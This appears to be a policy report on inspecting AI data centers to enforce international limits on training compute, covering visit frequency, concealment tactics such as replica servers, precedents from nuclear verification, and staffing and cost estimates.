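| 10^25 FLOP | 28 hours | 23 days | over 4 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11.5 days | 230 days | 44 years |

The three smallest sizes are the thresholds in the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The thresholds suit small clusters. Sixteen H100s, the most the agreement would allow outside a monitored facility, would take 7.3 days to reach the lowest threshold and two years to reach the highest.

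At a site with 100,800 accelerators, periodic visits cannot enforce these thresholds. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but the example site could complete four runs of 10^24 FLOP in that time. The draft therefore requires continuous on-site verification, and operators would have to switch off chips where the available methods can't give enough assurance. The draft's numbers are best guesses, open to revision. Periodic visits start to look plausible with a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

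### The chance that a visit falls during a run

Suppose inspectors make k visits a year on average and decide by chance each morning whether to go. Each day then has a k/365 chance of a visit, and the chance that a run of T days passes without one is (1 − k/365)^T. This is very close to e^(−kT/365), where e is about 2.718, so:

chance of a visit during the run = 1 − e^(−kT/365)

| Run at the example site | 4 visits a year | 12 visits | 52 visits | Visits needed for 95% |
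|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, whole site | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | about 9,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP, whole site | 1% | 4% | 15% | about 950 |
| 10^26 FLOP, whole site | 12% | 31% | 81% | about 95 |
| 10^25 FLOP, 5 percent of the site | 22% | 53% | 96% | about 48 |
| 10^26 FLOP, 5 percent of the site | 92% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 5 |

The operator chooses how fast to run, so inspectors can't assume the favourable case in the bottom row. But an operator that used the whole site for 11.5 days would have to stop serving its customers, and those customers' invoices would show the gap.

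Inspectors can be in the building during a run and still miss it. If each visit during a run has a 50 percent chance of exposing it, this has the same effect as halving the number of visits. The 81 percent in the table falls to 56, and the 92 percent falls to 72. Even these lower figures assume that each visit has an independent chance of exposing the run. A disguise that defeats the team's instruments in March will probably defeat them again in April, so inspectors should vary their methods as well as their dates.

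### Fixed dates and random dates

If inspectors came on fixed dates four times a year, the operator could fit seven complete 11.5-day runs between one visit and the next. With 12 fixed dates, it could fit two. It could also pause a longer run for each visit and then resume from a checkpoint.

If inspectors visit once a month on a random day, an operator inspected on the 5th knows that they won't return that month. An annual quota has the same weakness, because once inspectors have used the last visit, the operator knows that they won't return until the new year. Wasil and colleagues point to New START, which provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, as a suggestive precedent for data centers. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections, which respond to a suspicion, in any one country each year. A national quota also allows few visits per site in a country with many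 sites. Eighteen visits a year divided among ten sites like the example would give each site a 5.5 percent chance of a visit during an 11.5-day run.

Deciding each day separately whether to visit avoids this problem, because a visit yesterday doesn't make one tomorrow any less likely. But it makes the workload uneven. With an average of 12 visits a year, inspectors would make between 8 and 16 in about four years out of five. If the host insisted on a cap, the parties could set it at 20, and the daily decisions would call for more visits in only about 1 percent of years.

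Random timing is less useful for finding missing chips, because stolen accelerators will still be missing at the next visit, whenever it comes. It is more important to limit the longest gap between visits. If someone took 1,008 accelerators from the example site and installed them elsewhere, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 115 days. Four evenly spaced visits a year would never leave a gap that long, but four random visits would leave the theft undiscovered for more than 115 days 28 percent of the time, even if every visit included a perfect count. Inspectors should therefore count chips at least every three months and make additional random visits to check how the site is using them. The 2025 draft sets a similar schedule for paperwork, with an updated chip register every 90 days and 14 days' notice of any planned transfer so that inspectors can watch it.

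### What an operator can change before inspectors arrive

Even an unannounced team takes time to show its papers at the gate and walk to the hall. The table shows what an operator could do in that time, or with longer notice, assuming 50 technicians who need 20 minutes per tray and five minutes per cable.

| Notice | What the operator could change |
|---|---|
| Minutes | stop a job, clear the accelerators' memory, restore a speed limit on the network ports, send away a 13 TB checkpoint (just over four minutes through one 400-gigabit port) |
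| One eight-hour shift | remove or install 1,200 trays, holding 4,800 accelerators |
| A little over nine hours | disconnect four network ports on every rack |
| Several days | bring in accelerators from another site, replace storage drives, build a false wall |
| About three months of working days | take out or rebuild the full network between racks |

Short notice thus protects the count and the inspection of the wiring, but inspectors still can't catch a computation in progress if the operator is willing to stop it. An operator can cancel a job almost as easily with ten minutes' warning as with 24 hours'. For evidence of use, inspectors depend on meters and logs that were recording before they arrived.

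Some notice is hard to avoid because the host has to check the inspectors' identities and may want to examine their instruments. Most of this can happen in advance. The parties could agree on a list of inspectors, issue long-term visas and keep approved instruments under joint seal near the site. Inspectors could also tell the government that a team is coming without naming the site until the team is on its way. If there were ten possible destinations, an operator that wanted to hide something would have to prepare all ten.

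Scher and colleagues allow 24 hours between the decision to hold a challenge inspection and access to the site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The same arrangement would make a routine visit at a day's notice much more useful for counting chips, because the operator would have trouble moving 1,200 trays past observers at the gate.

### How the IAEA chooses its timetable

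Nuclear inspectors also base the frequency of their visits on how long a violation would take. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines "conversion time" as the time a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal parts for a bomb, if it had already built and tested everything else it needed. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take seven to ten days. Pure compounds of either would take one to three weeks, material in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months.

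The IAEA decides how often to inspect based on "detection time", the time available to discover a diversion. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The IAEA may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. An AI inspectorate could likewise allow more time to detect missing chips in a state where it has found no sign of a secret data center, since the chips are less useful without one. It should not relax its checks on how chips are used on the same grounds, because an operator can misuse them without moving them.

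IAEA inspectors want to be able to conclude that no significant quantity of nuclear material has gone missing from a plant over a full accounting period. They also check periodically during the year in case someone removes a large amount at once. According to IAEA guidance, fuel fabrication plants usually have a full inventory check once a year, with smaller inspections in between.

Many of those smaller checks are short-notice random inspections, and they work in four steps:

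1. The operator reports each delivery and shipment to the inspectorate, normally on the same day, in what inspectors call a mailbox declaration.
2. The operator keeps newly arrived material untouched for an agreed minimum time.
3. Inspectors arrive at short notice on a date the operator could not predict.
4. Only on arrival do they say which items they want to examine.

The minimum storage time gives every delivery a chance of being selected, even if no inspector was present when it arrived. The operator files its declaration before the inspectors arrive, so it can't adjust the figures once they are there. Inspectors may also visit several plants at once so that one plant can't lend material to another for the count.

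A data center could adopt the procedure for chips with few changes. The operator would keep new accelerators in their boxes for, say, two weeks, much as it already keeps failed ones in the cage. A holding period also helps with short training runs. If the operator has to keep each job's records and checkpoints for R days after the job ends, inspectors who visit during those days can still examine it, and the formula becomes 1 − e^(−k(T+R)/365).

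If records were kept for 90 days, 12 random visits a year would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of arriving at least once while the records of a 2-hour-45-minute run still existed, up from 0.4 percent. For an 11.5-day run, the chance would be 96 percent. The length of the run would therefore make little difference, but inspectors would rely heavily on the records not having been falsified.

Shavit proposes weight fingerprints that would keep the evidence on the chips themselves. He insists that they be taken at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each one. Inspectors need random dates for the same reason. If each chip stored a fingerprint every ten days on average, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP on the whole example site would leave about 1,150 chips with a fingerprint from the second half of the run, after it had passed a limit of 10^24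 FLOP. A later sample of 300 chips would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them (arithmetic). If chips with this feature were common, inspectors could enforce even a low limit by visiting every month or two.

Finding the run afterwards may still be too late because, as Shavit notes, people can copy the weights of a forbidden model without detection. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, he suggests looking for runs that have used only a fraction of it and sampling chips continually. A run using the whole example site would pass a quarter of 10^26 FLOP in under three days, so stopping such a run requires a result within days.

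### Inspectors who stay

Ansari rates periodic and surprise inspections as deployable now, but notes they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. He also cites a four-level framework for auditing AI companies, whose creators said the highest level was not yet technically or organizationally feasible. That level combines short-notice visits with hardware attestation, destructive testing and continuous monitoring for deception. A resident team could provide part of that monitoring with ordinary equipment.

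The best-known precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years. They watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah.

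This method is called portal monitoring. The inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and X-ray some of them, but according to Scher and colleagues they could not go inside the trucks or the factory. They didn't need to know how the factory worked, because a banned missile was no use to the Soviet army until it left the plant, and it was too big to leave unnoticed. Baker points out that the two countries accepted inspections for these missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher.

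Portal monitoring would work for the accelerators at a data center. Inspectors at the gate could scan each outgoing load and compare any trays in it with the replacement log. They would have to check cars as well as trucks, because four accelerators take up far less room than a missile.

Portal monitoring would not work for a trained model, because the operator can send it out over a cable. The example site exchanges about 0.2 GB per second with its customers when serving text at full output. The operator could send out the example model's 2 TB of weights in 28 hours by increasing that traffic by 10 percent, or in less than 12 days by increasing it by 1 percent. The traffic would normally be encrypted, so the inspectors could measure its volume but not read it. The operator might not need to move the model at all, since the racks that trained it could also run it. Someone off site could also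 order the training to start over the network.

A resident team would therefore need to work inside the building, which would make it more intrusive than the team at Votkinsk. It could monitor power, heat and network readings for each hall, open racks at random and check the job scheduler while jobs were running. It could also attend repairs, so that breaking a seal would not interrupt continuity. At the example site's low repair rate, attending every tray opening would take about 25 minutes a day. At the high rate it would take 16 hours a day, so the team would have to choose which repairs to attend.

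The main advantage of resident inspectors is that they can respond quickly. If software detected the rhythm of a training run from five minutes of power readings, as Kimpson and colleagues propose, a team already in the building would have more than two hours to reach the racks before a whole-site run hit 10^24 FLOP. The team could not interrupt a run of 10^22 FLOP, which takes 99 seconds. For a threshold that low, inspectors would have to approve the code before it ran, as the 2025 draft requires, or rely on physical limits such as slow links between racks.

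Staffing one post day and night takes about five resident inspectors, so thirty could staff six posts. Scher and colleagues give two domestic precedents for a permanent presence at private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. These inspectors work for their own government, though. A government would be much warier of letting a rival's inspectors spend years inside a building that holds its companies' models. It might confine them to a control room unless an alarm gave them a reason to enter the data hall.

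### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. War on the Rocks recounts that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The Soviet side also had to consider how much spying the visits might allow. The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language as well.

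The difference between three and seven visits a year would also be worth arguing over at the example site. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on 5 percent of the accelerators, the chance that at least one random visit falls during the run is 85 percent with three visits a year and 99 percent with seven. If the same run used the whole site, the chances would be 9 and 20 percent. The formula doesn't determine whether 20 percent is enough. It might deter the kind of cheater that Shavit has in mind, who breaks a rule only if he can still appear to comply. It would do little to reassure a government that expected a single undetected run to give its rival a decisive lead.

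The negotiators of 1963 never agreed on a number of inspections. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which needed inspectors. AI negotiators who could not agree on resident teams could make a similar compromise. They could set the limit at 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24, inspect the example site about twice a week, and leave smaller runs unregulated.

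## Concealment before and during a visit

Even two visits a week would achieve little if the operator could stage what inspectors saw. The most detailed public allegation of staging concerns AI servers stored in a warehouse, where prosecutors say cheap replicas stood in for equipment already sent to China.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The company then allegedly had a logistics firm repack servers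 in unmarked boxes and ship them to China without a US license. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of working with the buyer's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-center space. Prosecutors say the auditor was off site during one inspection, enjoying himself at the buyer's expense, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

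The Justice Department alleges that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the company's auditors, including some in a rented warehouse for an August 2025 audit. Law in Action's *For the Love of Motherland* describes alleged messages about bringing in 100 people, including forklift operators, and arranging meals and a shuttle bus. Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared in December 2025, when the US Commerce Department came to check the purchases. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, and prosecutors say the two used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

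Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave 2 November as the start date for Liaw's trial. No outlet appears to have reported a verdict by early December. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* described the allegations as not established in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

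### Checks that would have exposed the replicas

Anyone who tried to switch on one of these replicas would have found that it didn't work. A warehouse may lack the power supply for an AI server, but the officer could have picked five boxes at random, sealed them and had them taken to a data center for testing. If half the boxes had held replicas, the five would have included at least one 97 percent of the time.

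The officer needed to choose the boxes at random and switch them on. Reading the labels on randomly chosen boxes would not have exposed a well-prepared replica, because its labels are correct. If the host had chosen which servers to switch on, it could have kept a few real ones for the purpose.

Attestation would also expose a working server with someone else's serial number. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. An unnamed person involved in smuggling told the site that some of Super Micro's customers had passed these checks by copying the serial numbers of servers they had bought and attaching them to other servers. The report made this weakness of serial numbers public eight months before the August 2025 audit.

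A search for duplicate numbers might not have caught those customers. Inspectors find a duplicate only if they see both the copy and the original, and they are unlikely to see an original that is in China. Attestation doesn't depend on finding the original, because the secret key stays inside the missing chip.

The auditors could also have asked why so much expensive equipment was in storage. Assuming servers lose their value evenly over four years, $510 million worth would lose more than $10 million a month in storage. An honest buyer might also store servers while waiting for a hall to be finished. To check, the auditors could have called the landlord named in the lease and asked how much space and power the buyer had rented. UDN reports that prosecutors in the separate Taiwanese case also allege that the defendants misled auditors about rented space, which one defendant denies.

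Staging replicas costs little compared with the value of the servers. If 100 workers were each paid $200 a day for ten days, labour would cost $200,000, or 0.04 percent of the servers' $510 million value. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the expense to deter a smuggler from staging replicas, and need checks that a replica will fail however much work went into it.

### Other tactics inspectors should expect

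An operator that runs a working data center has more ways to deceive inspectors than a buyer with a warehouse.

| Tactic | What it has to achieve | What it costs the operator | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators borrowed from another site | both sites look full when inspectors count | transport, labour and lost computing time | one identity at two sites, or simultaneous counts |
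| Undeclared room | no door, cable or pipe leads inspectors to it | separate power and cooling, or false readings on shared systems | missing floor space, or unexplained power and heat |
| Run paused for the visit | nothing forbidden is running when inspectors look | a few days' delay | work that stops and restarts around visits |
| Run disguised as other work | readings resemble permitted work | slower training | re-running, or comparison with recordings of permitted work |
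| False job records | all records of the job agree | a false account chosen before inspectors pick their days | storage counters, repair tickets and customers' invoices |
| Artificial loads | missing accelerators seem to use power | electricity and equipment | no correct answers to a timed computation |
| Delay at the gate | enough time to stop or remove something | suspicion, or an "unverified" rating | departing vehicles and sudden changes in meter readings |

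### Chips shown at two sites

Suppose a state has two sites like the example and has secretly removed 14 racks, or 1,008 accelerators, from one of them. After inspectors count the full site, the operator could move 252 trays from it to the depleted site before the inspectors arrive there. Fifty technicians, each taking 20 minutes per tray, could remove the trays in 1.7 hours and install them in another 1.7. If the sites were two hours apart by road, the whole move would take less than six hours.

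Identity checks make such a loan much harder. The borrowed accelerators' serial numbers are in the first site's ledger, so the operator would have to relabel them, but attestation would still return their original identities. The operator could instead list them in both ledgers, but inspectors would find the duplicates as soon as they combined the two lists. Simultaneous visits therefore matter most where inspectors can't rely on attestation, as with chips whose maker belongs to the inspected state.

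Visiting most of a country's sites at once is not enough if the state knows in advance which ones will be visited. A state with ten sites and a week's notice of visits to nine could cover any shortfall at those nine with accelerators from the tenth. Inspectors should either visit all ten together or keep their destinations secret until it is too late to move anything. A cheaper arrangement would be to send full teams to a few sites and post observers at the gates of the others, to stop accelerators from leaving or arriving during the count.

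### Pausing or disguising a run

Pausing a run is only a small setback for the operator. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 5 percent of the example site takes 23 days, and pausing it for a three-day visit would extend it to 26. The operator could use the accelerators to serve customers in the meantime.

The interruption may still be visible in readings taken before and after the visit. Inspectors should compare readings from the hours before the operator received notice with those from the hours after it, and check whether any change reverses after they leave. One such change could be a coincidence. But if a large job stops in a particular hall on one day in ten for ordinary reasons, the chance of a stop on the day of notice for three visits in a row is one in a thousand. That pattern would justify a closer look at the hall.

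Inspectors could also give notice and then not come. If they gave notice every week and the operator paused the 23-day run for three days each time, the run would take about 40 days. An honest operator would lose little beyond the time its staff spent preparing. It might still reasonably object to preparing for visits that don't happen, so the parties would have to agree on the practice beforehand.

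Year-round metering makes it useless to pause a run during visits, because the operator would have to disguise the whole run. With the slowdowns Gargiulo and Kulp measured, the 23-day run would take 32 to 74 days, which would also give inspectors more time to visit while it is under way.

### Loads that imitate missing chips

If the operator had sold the 1,008 accelerators instead of moving them, it could have used heaters to match their power draw. The 14 racks would have drawn about 2 MW, so a year's electricity for the heaters would have cost about $1.4 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The accelerators would have been worth about $30 million at $30,000 each, as assumed for the enclosures, so expense would not stop this kind of fraud either.

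Turning the racks up and down at random moments might not expose heaters used to imitate their power draw, since a controller could copy the pattern from neighbouring racks. Inspectors should run a timed computation on the racks at the same time, because a heater can match the power reading but can't return the computation's results.

### Delay at the gate

In June 1991 Iraqi officials refused to let an IAEA team into a military site near Fallujah. Meanwhile, the inspectors photographed trucks leaving the site, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots into the air. The trucks carried parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. In early July Iraq admitted that it had a program to build calutrons.

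The delay failed because the equipment was bulky and the inspectors could see the vehicles. An operator who delayed inspectors at a data center to move hardware would run a similar risk, but one who only wanted to stop a computation would not.

An agreement should set a maximum time between arrival and entry, such as 30 minutes. If the host takes longer, inspectors should record the delay and report what it prevented them from checking. A guard may have a good reason for the delay, such as a fire alarm or a missing name on the access list, so one late entry isn't evidence of a violation. Inspectors can still ask for the meter readings from the waiting period and compare them with the rest of the day.

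### Why a false count is hard to maintain

The heaters falsify only one of the inspectors' measurements. To make 14 empty racks look full all year, the operator would also have to supply dummies with the right labels and get the heat into the cooling water. The network counters would have to show traffic from those racks, the scheduler would have to list jobs on them, and the storage counters would have to show matching reads and writes. Customers or the operator's own staff would also have to account for the work.

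Real accelerators also break. At the American supercomputing center's replacement rate, 1,008 accelerators would need four or five replacements a year, and the chance of needing none is about 1 percent. The operator might invent some failures, but it would then need dead units to show inspectors or return to the maker. Nvidia said it provides no service or support for diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*), so the missing chips should also disappear from Nvidia's repair records.

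At the example site, which has 100 rows of 14 racks, about one full row would go a year without a replacement by chance. A year without repairs therefore would not prove that a row's racks were empty, but inspectors should use the repair history to decide where to open trays.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if their errors are independent. If five independent checks each have a 30 percent chance of exposing the fraud, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent. But if a single false record would defeat three of them, those three count as one check, and the chance falls to 66 percent. When inspectors add a check, they should therefore ask who controls the data behind it, because another report from the same operator's software may add almost nothing.

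A state might control all of these records, and could order the utility, customs officers and local customers to make theirs match the operator's. This is a serious objection, particularly for records of how accelerators were used.

The state cannot rewrite records outside its control, such as a foreign chipmaker's sales and repair files, invoices held by customers abroad, and the hashes, serial numbers and fingerprints that inspectors took away on earlier visits. It also cannot prepare for a random choice that inspectors have not yet made. If they pick a tray and send it a new challenge while the rack is disconnected from the network, the state cannot use forged paperwork to produce the response of a missing accelerator.

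This protection is weaker when the state also controls the chipmaker, and therefore its sales records and certificates. Inspectors would still have their own measurements and the files from earlier visits, so a state planning such a fraud would do best to start before the first inspection. The first full count should therefore include more physical examinations and timed computations than later counts.

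Someone must also falsify each extra record, and that person may later talk. The alleged Super Micro scheme would have involved the buyer's executives, several brokers and perhaps 100 warehouse workers. One of the three defendants has made a deal with prosecutors. A government can frighten its employees more than a smuggling ring can, but it would have to keep them quiet for as long as the agreement lasted.

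## What it would cost to inspect the world's AI data centers

The number of staff an inspectorate would need for all these checks depends mainly on the number of sites. No public list covers every AI data center. The most complete one comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, building permits and company statements.

### How many sites and accelerators there are

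In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 GW in total. The five largest accounted for 4.4 GW, or 28 percent. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, could draw 1,246 MW, about six times as much as the example site.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. If the untracked equipment is about as efficient, the world total is roughly 35 GW. The example site's computing equipment draws about 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including storage and networking, so 35 GW would supply about 17.4 million accelerators. The confidence interval gives a range of 10 to 26 million. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has said it shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. With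 another year of sales, and with chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei included, 17 million seems plausible.

The number of sites is harder to estimate because small ones attract little attention. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a threshold for inclusion of roughly 100 MW at full size, or about 50,000 accelerators, with a lower bar outside the United States. Below that size, the calculations here rely on an assumed split:

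- 100 sites with at least 50,000 accelerators, averaging 90,000
- 400 sites with 5,000 to 50,000, averaging 15,000
- 1,500 sites with 750 to 5,000, averaging 1,500

These add up to 17.25 million accelerators, close to the estimate based on power. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists two clusters in the middle group's size range, one of 8,192 GPUs at the cloud company CoreWeave and one of 13,800 at the French developer Mistral. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also describes a separate database of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers, so 500 sites is a reasonable order of magnitude, although several clusters can share a building.

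| Smallest site inspected | Sites | Share of accelerators covered | Most that a site just below the threshold could compute in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 accelerators | 100 | 52% | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 5,000 accelerators | 500 | 86% | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 750 accelerators | 2,000 | 99% | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column matters most when choosing a threshold. If an agreement limited training runs to 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 50,000 accelerators would exempt sites that could each complete 15 such runs a year. A threshold of 5,000 would nearly match the limit, though several exempt sites could still work together. The lowest threshold is roughly the size at which the November 2026 US rule on remote access applies. It would quadruple the number of sites and cover another 13 percent of the accelerators.

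All these figures will soon be out of date. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 rose by 300 MW in November, which would power about 150,000 accelerators. A threshold set in accelerators would therefore cover more sites each year unless the parties raised it.

### Workloads of existing inspectorates

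The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, or a little over two per facility. They say about 100 international civil servants enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. For comparison, the United States completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, but a single officer can make one of those, and many involve much simpler goods than a hall full of servers.

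Visiting 500 AI sites four times a year would take 2,000 visits annually. That number is not unusual, since it is lower than the IAEA's activities and slightly higher than the American checks. But each visit could involve an unusual amount of work, because the example site alone has 25,200 trays.

### A staffing model

Suppose that each visit takes four inspectors five days on site and five days of preparation, travel and report writing, for a total of 40 person-days. An inspector who works 200 days a year can join 20 such visits, so the 2,000 visits would need 400 inspectors, each spending 100 days a year on site. With the same schedule, 100 sites would need 80 inspectors and 2,000 sites 1,600.

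The estimate depends heavily on how much of the world's capacity Epoch's list covers. If it covers only 30 percent, and the additional accelerators are in sites of 15,000 accelerators each, there would be about 580 more sites and the inspectorate would need about 860 people instead of 400.

Four inspectors are also too few for a site as large as the example. Working in pairs, they have 80 team-hours in a five-day week, but identity checks at 300 racks alone would take 100. The next table shows the staff required to visit each of the 100 large sites four times a year, if all of them resembled the example. It assumes that the walk-through, meters, wiring and records take another 80 team-hours per visit.

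| Racks checked per visit | Team-hours, including other work | Inspectors per visit | Inspectors needed for 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 112 | 6 | 120 |
| 300 | 180 | 10 | 200 |
| 950 | 397 | 20 | 400 |
| all 1,400 | 547 | 28 | 560 |

Sampling 950 racks instead of 95 takes just over three times the staff, because the other work stays the same. Checking every rack costs only 40 percent more than checking 950. If an agreement set a low limit on training runs, a full check might be worth the extra effort, since inspectors would no longer have to argue about probabilities for the racks they had opened.

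### When a resident team is cheaper

A resident team of six uses 1,200 person-days a year, the same as 30 visits by four inspectors or 12 visits by ten. An inspectorate that planned to visit the example site every two weeks with a full team would use less staff time if it stationed a resident team there instead.

A short visit by two inspectors, each spending one day on site and two days on travel and preparation, takes six person-days, so a resident team would use as much staff time as 200 short visits. The example site would need about 95 random visits a year for a good chance of catching a whole-site run of 10^26 FLOP in progress. That many short visits would take 570 person-days, less than half the staff time of a resident team, while visits by four inspectors would take 3,800. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would require about 950 visits, so a resident team is the only realistic choice there.

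Resident inspectors might make sense first at the largest sites. Thirty inspectors, as many as the Americans had at Votkinsk, would be enough to station six at each of the five largest data centers, which by the estimate above hold about an eighth of the world's power capacity for AI. Six people would be stretched at a site the size of Colossus 2, since they could keep little more than one post staffed day and night.

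### The annual bill

The prices in this table are round assumptions for the plan of 400 inspectors and 2,000 visits.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 400 at $250,000 each, including benefits and training | $100 million |
| Analysts, managers and support staff | 400 at $200,000 each | $80 million |
| Travel | 8,000 trips at $5,000 | $40 million |
| Portable instruments | 100 sets at $500,000, replaced every five years | $10 million |
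| Seals, cameras and meters | $500,000 per site, replaced every five years | $50 million |
| Laboratory work | 200 accelerators at $100,000, including replacement | $20 million |
| Total | | $300 million |

Inspections would cost $150,000 per visit, or $600,000 per site. For comparison, Avellar and Grunewald note that the Trump administration requested $450 million for all of BIS in fiscal 2027. That budget has to cover export licensing as well as enforcement.

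Inspections would cost very little compared with the hardware being inspected. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks. At 35 GW, the servers and networks alone would be worth about $900 billion, and the inspectorate would cost 0.03 percent of that each year. Even if the assumptions are wrong by a factor of five, cost would be a weak reason to reject inspections.

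Inspections would cost more relative to the value of the hardware at small sites than at large ones. The example site's equipment would be worth about $5.3 billion, and four visits by ten inspectors would cost about $1.5 million a year, again 0.03 percent. At a site with 750 accelerators, worth about $39 million, four visits by four inspectors would cost 1.5 percent of the hardware's value every year. Few owners of small clusters would accept that fee, so governments or the larger operators would probably have to pay.

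### What operators would pay

The operator's direct costs start with escorts and preparation. If a visit to the example site occupied ten employees for ten days at $800 a day each, it would cost $80,000. Taking 300 racks out of service for 20 minutes each would lose 7,200 accelerator-hours, worth about $22,000 at an assumed $3 an hour.

Interrupted training could cost far more. Suppose one training run used the whole site, and removing any rack forced all the others to stop and spend half an hour reloading. Three hundred separate interruptions would then waste 150 hours of the entire site's time, worth about $45 million per visit. Stopping the run once, for the 20 hours that five teams need to test the racks, would cut the loss to about $6 million. The loss would be much smaller still if the run could continue without a few racks. Solar Open's developers, for example, kept a few servers out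 of their run. Inspectors should therefore agree with the operator beforehand on how to release racks for testing, without revealing which racks they will choose.

Estimates of what exposed secrets would cost are mostly guesswork. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposed agreement. If a leak would cost a company $1 billion and each visit added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak, the expected loss from each visit would be $1 million, nearly seven times what the inspectorate spends on it. The true probability could be much lower with good managed access, or higher if a rival's intelligence service chose the inspectors. Either way, it would make much more sense to spend more on covers, offline computers and careful vetting than to cut the travel budget.

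### Whether to reserve visits for risky cases

Avellar and Grunewald, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), consider on-site inspections effective but too labor-intensive and costly for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. They are advising BIS, which they say has a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that even $450 million would make up the shortfall. They would also let exporters or accredited outside auditors do some of the checking, although no accreditation system exists yet.

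One of their cheaper alternatives is a remote video inspection. In a directed walkthrough, an auditor tells staff where to point the camera and can ask them to open a particular tray and show its label. If two inspectors each spent a day preparing and a day on the call, this would take four person-days, a tenth of what a visit takes. Avellar and Grunewald warn that video is easier to stage than a physical visit, for instance with AI-generated footage. The replicas in the Super Micro case, with their transferred labels, would also have looked convincing on camera.

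An auditor could ask the staff to send the chip a new challenge during the call, but could not rule out a relay without confirming that the rack was disconnected. The two researchers recommend delay checks as a first screen. These checks work almost continuously once a chip is running, but not while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

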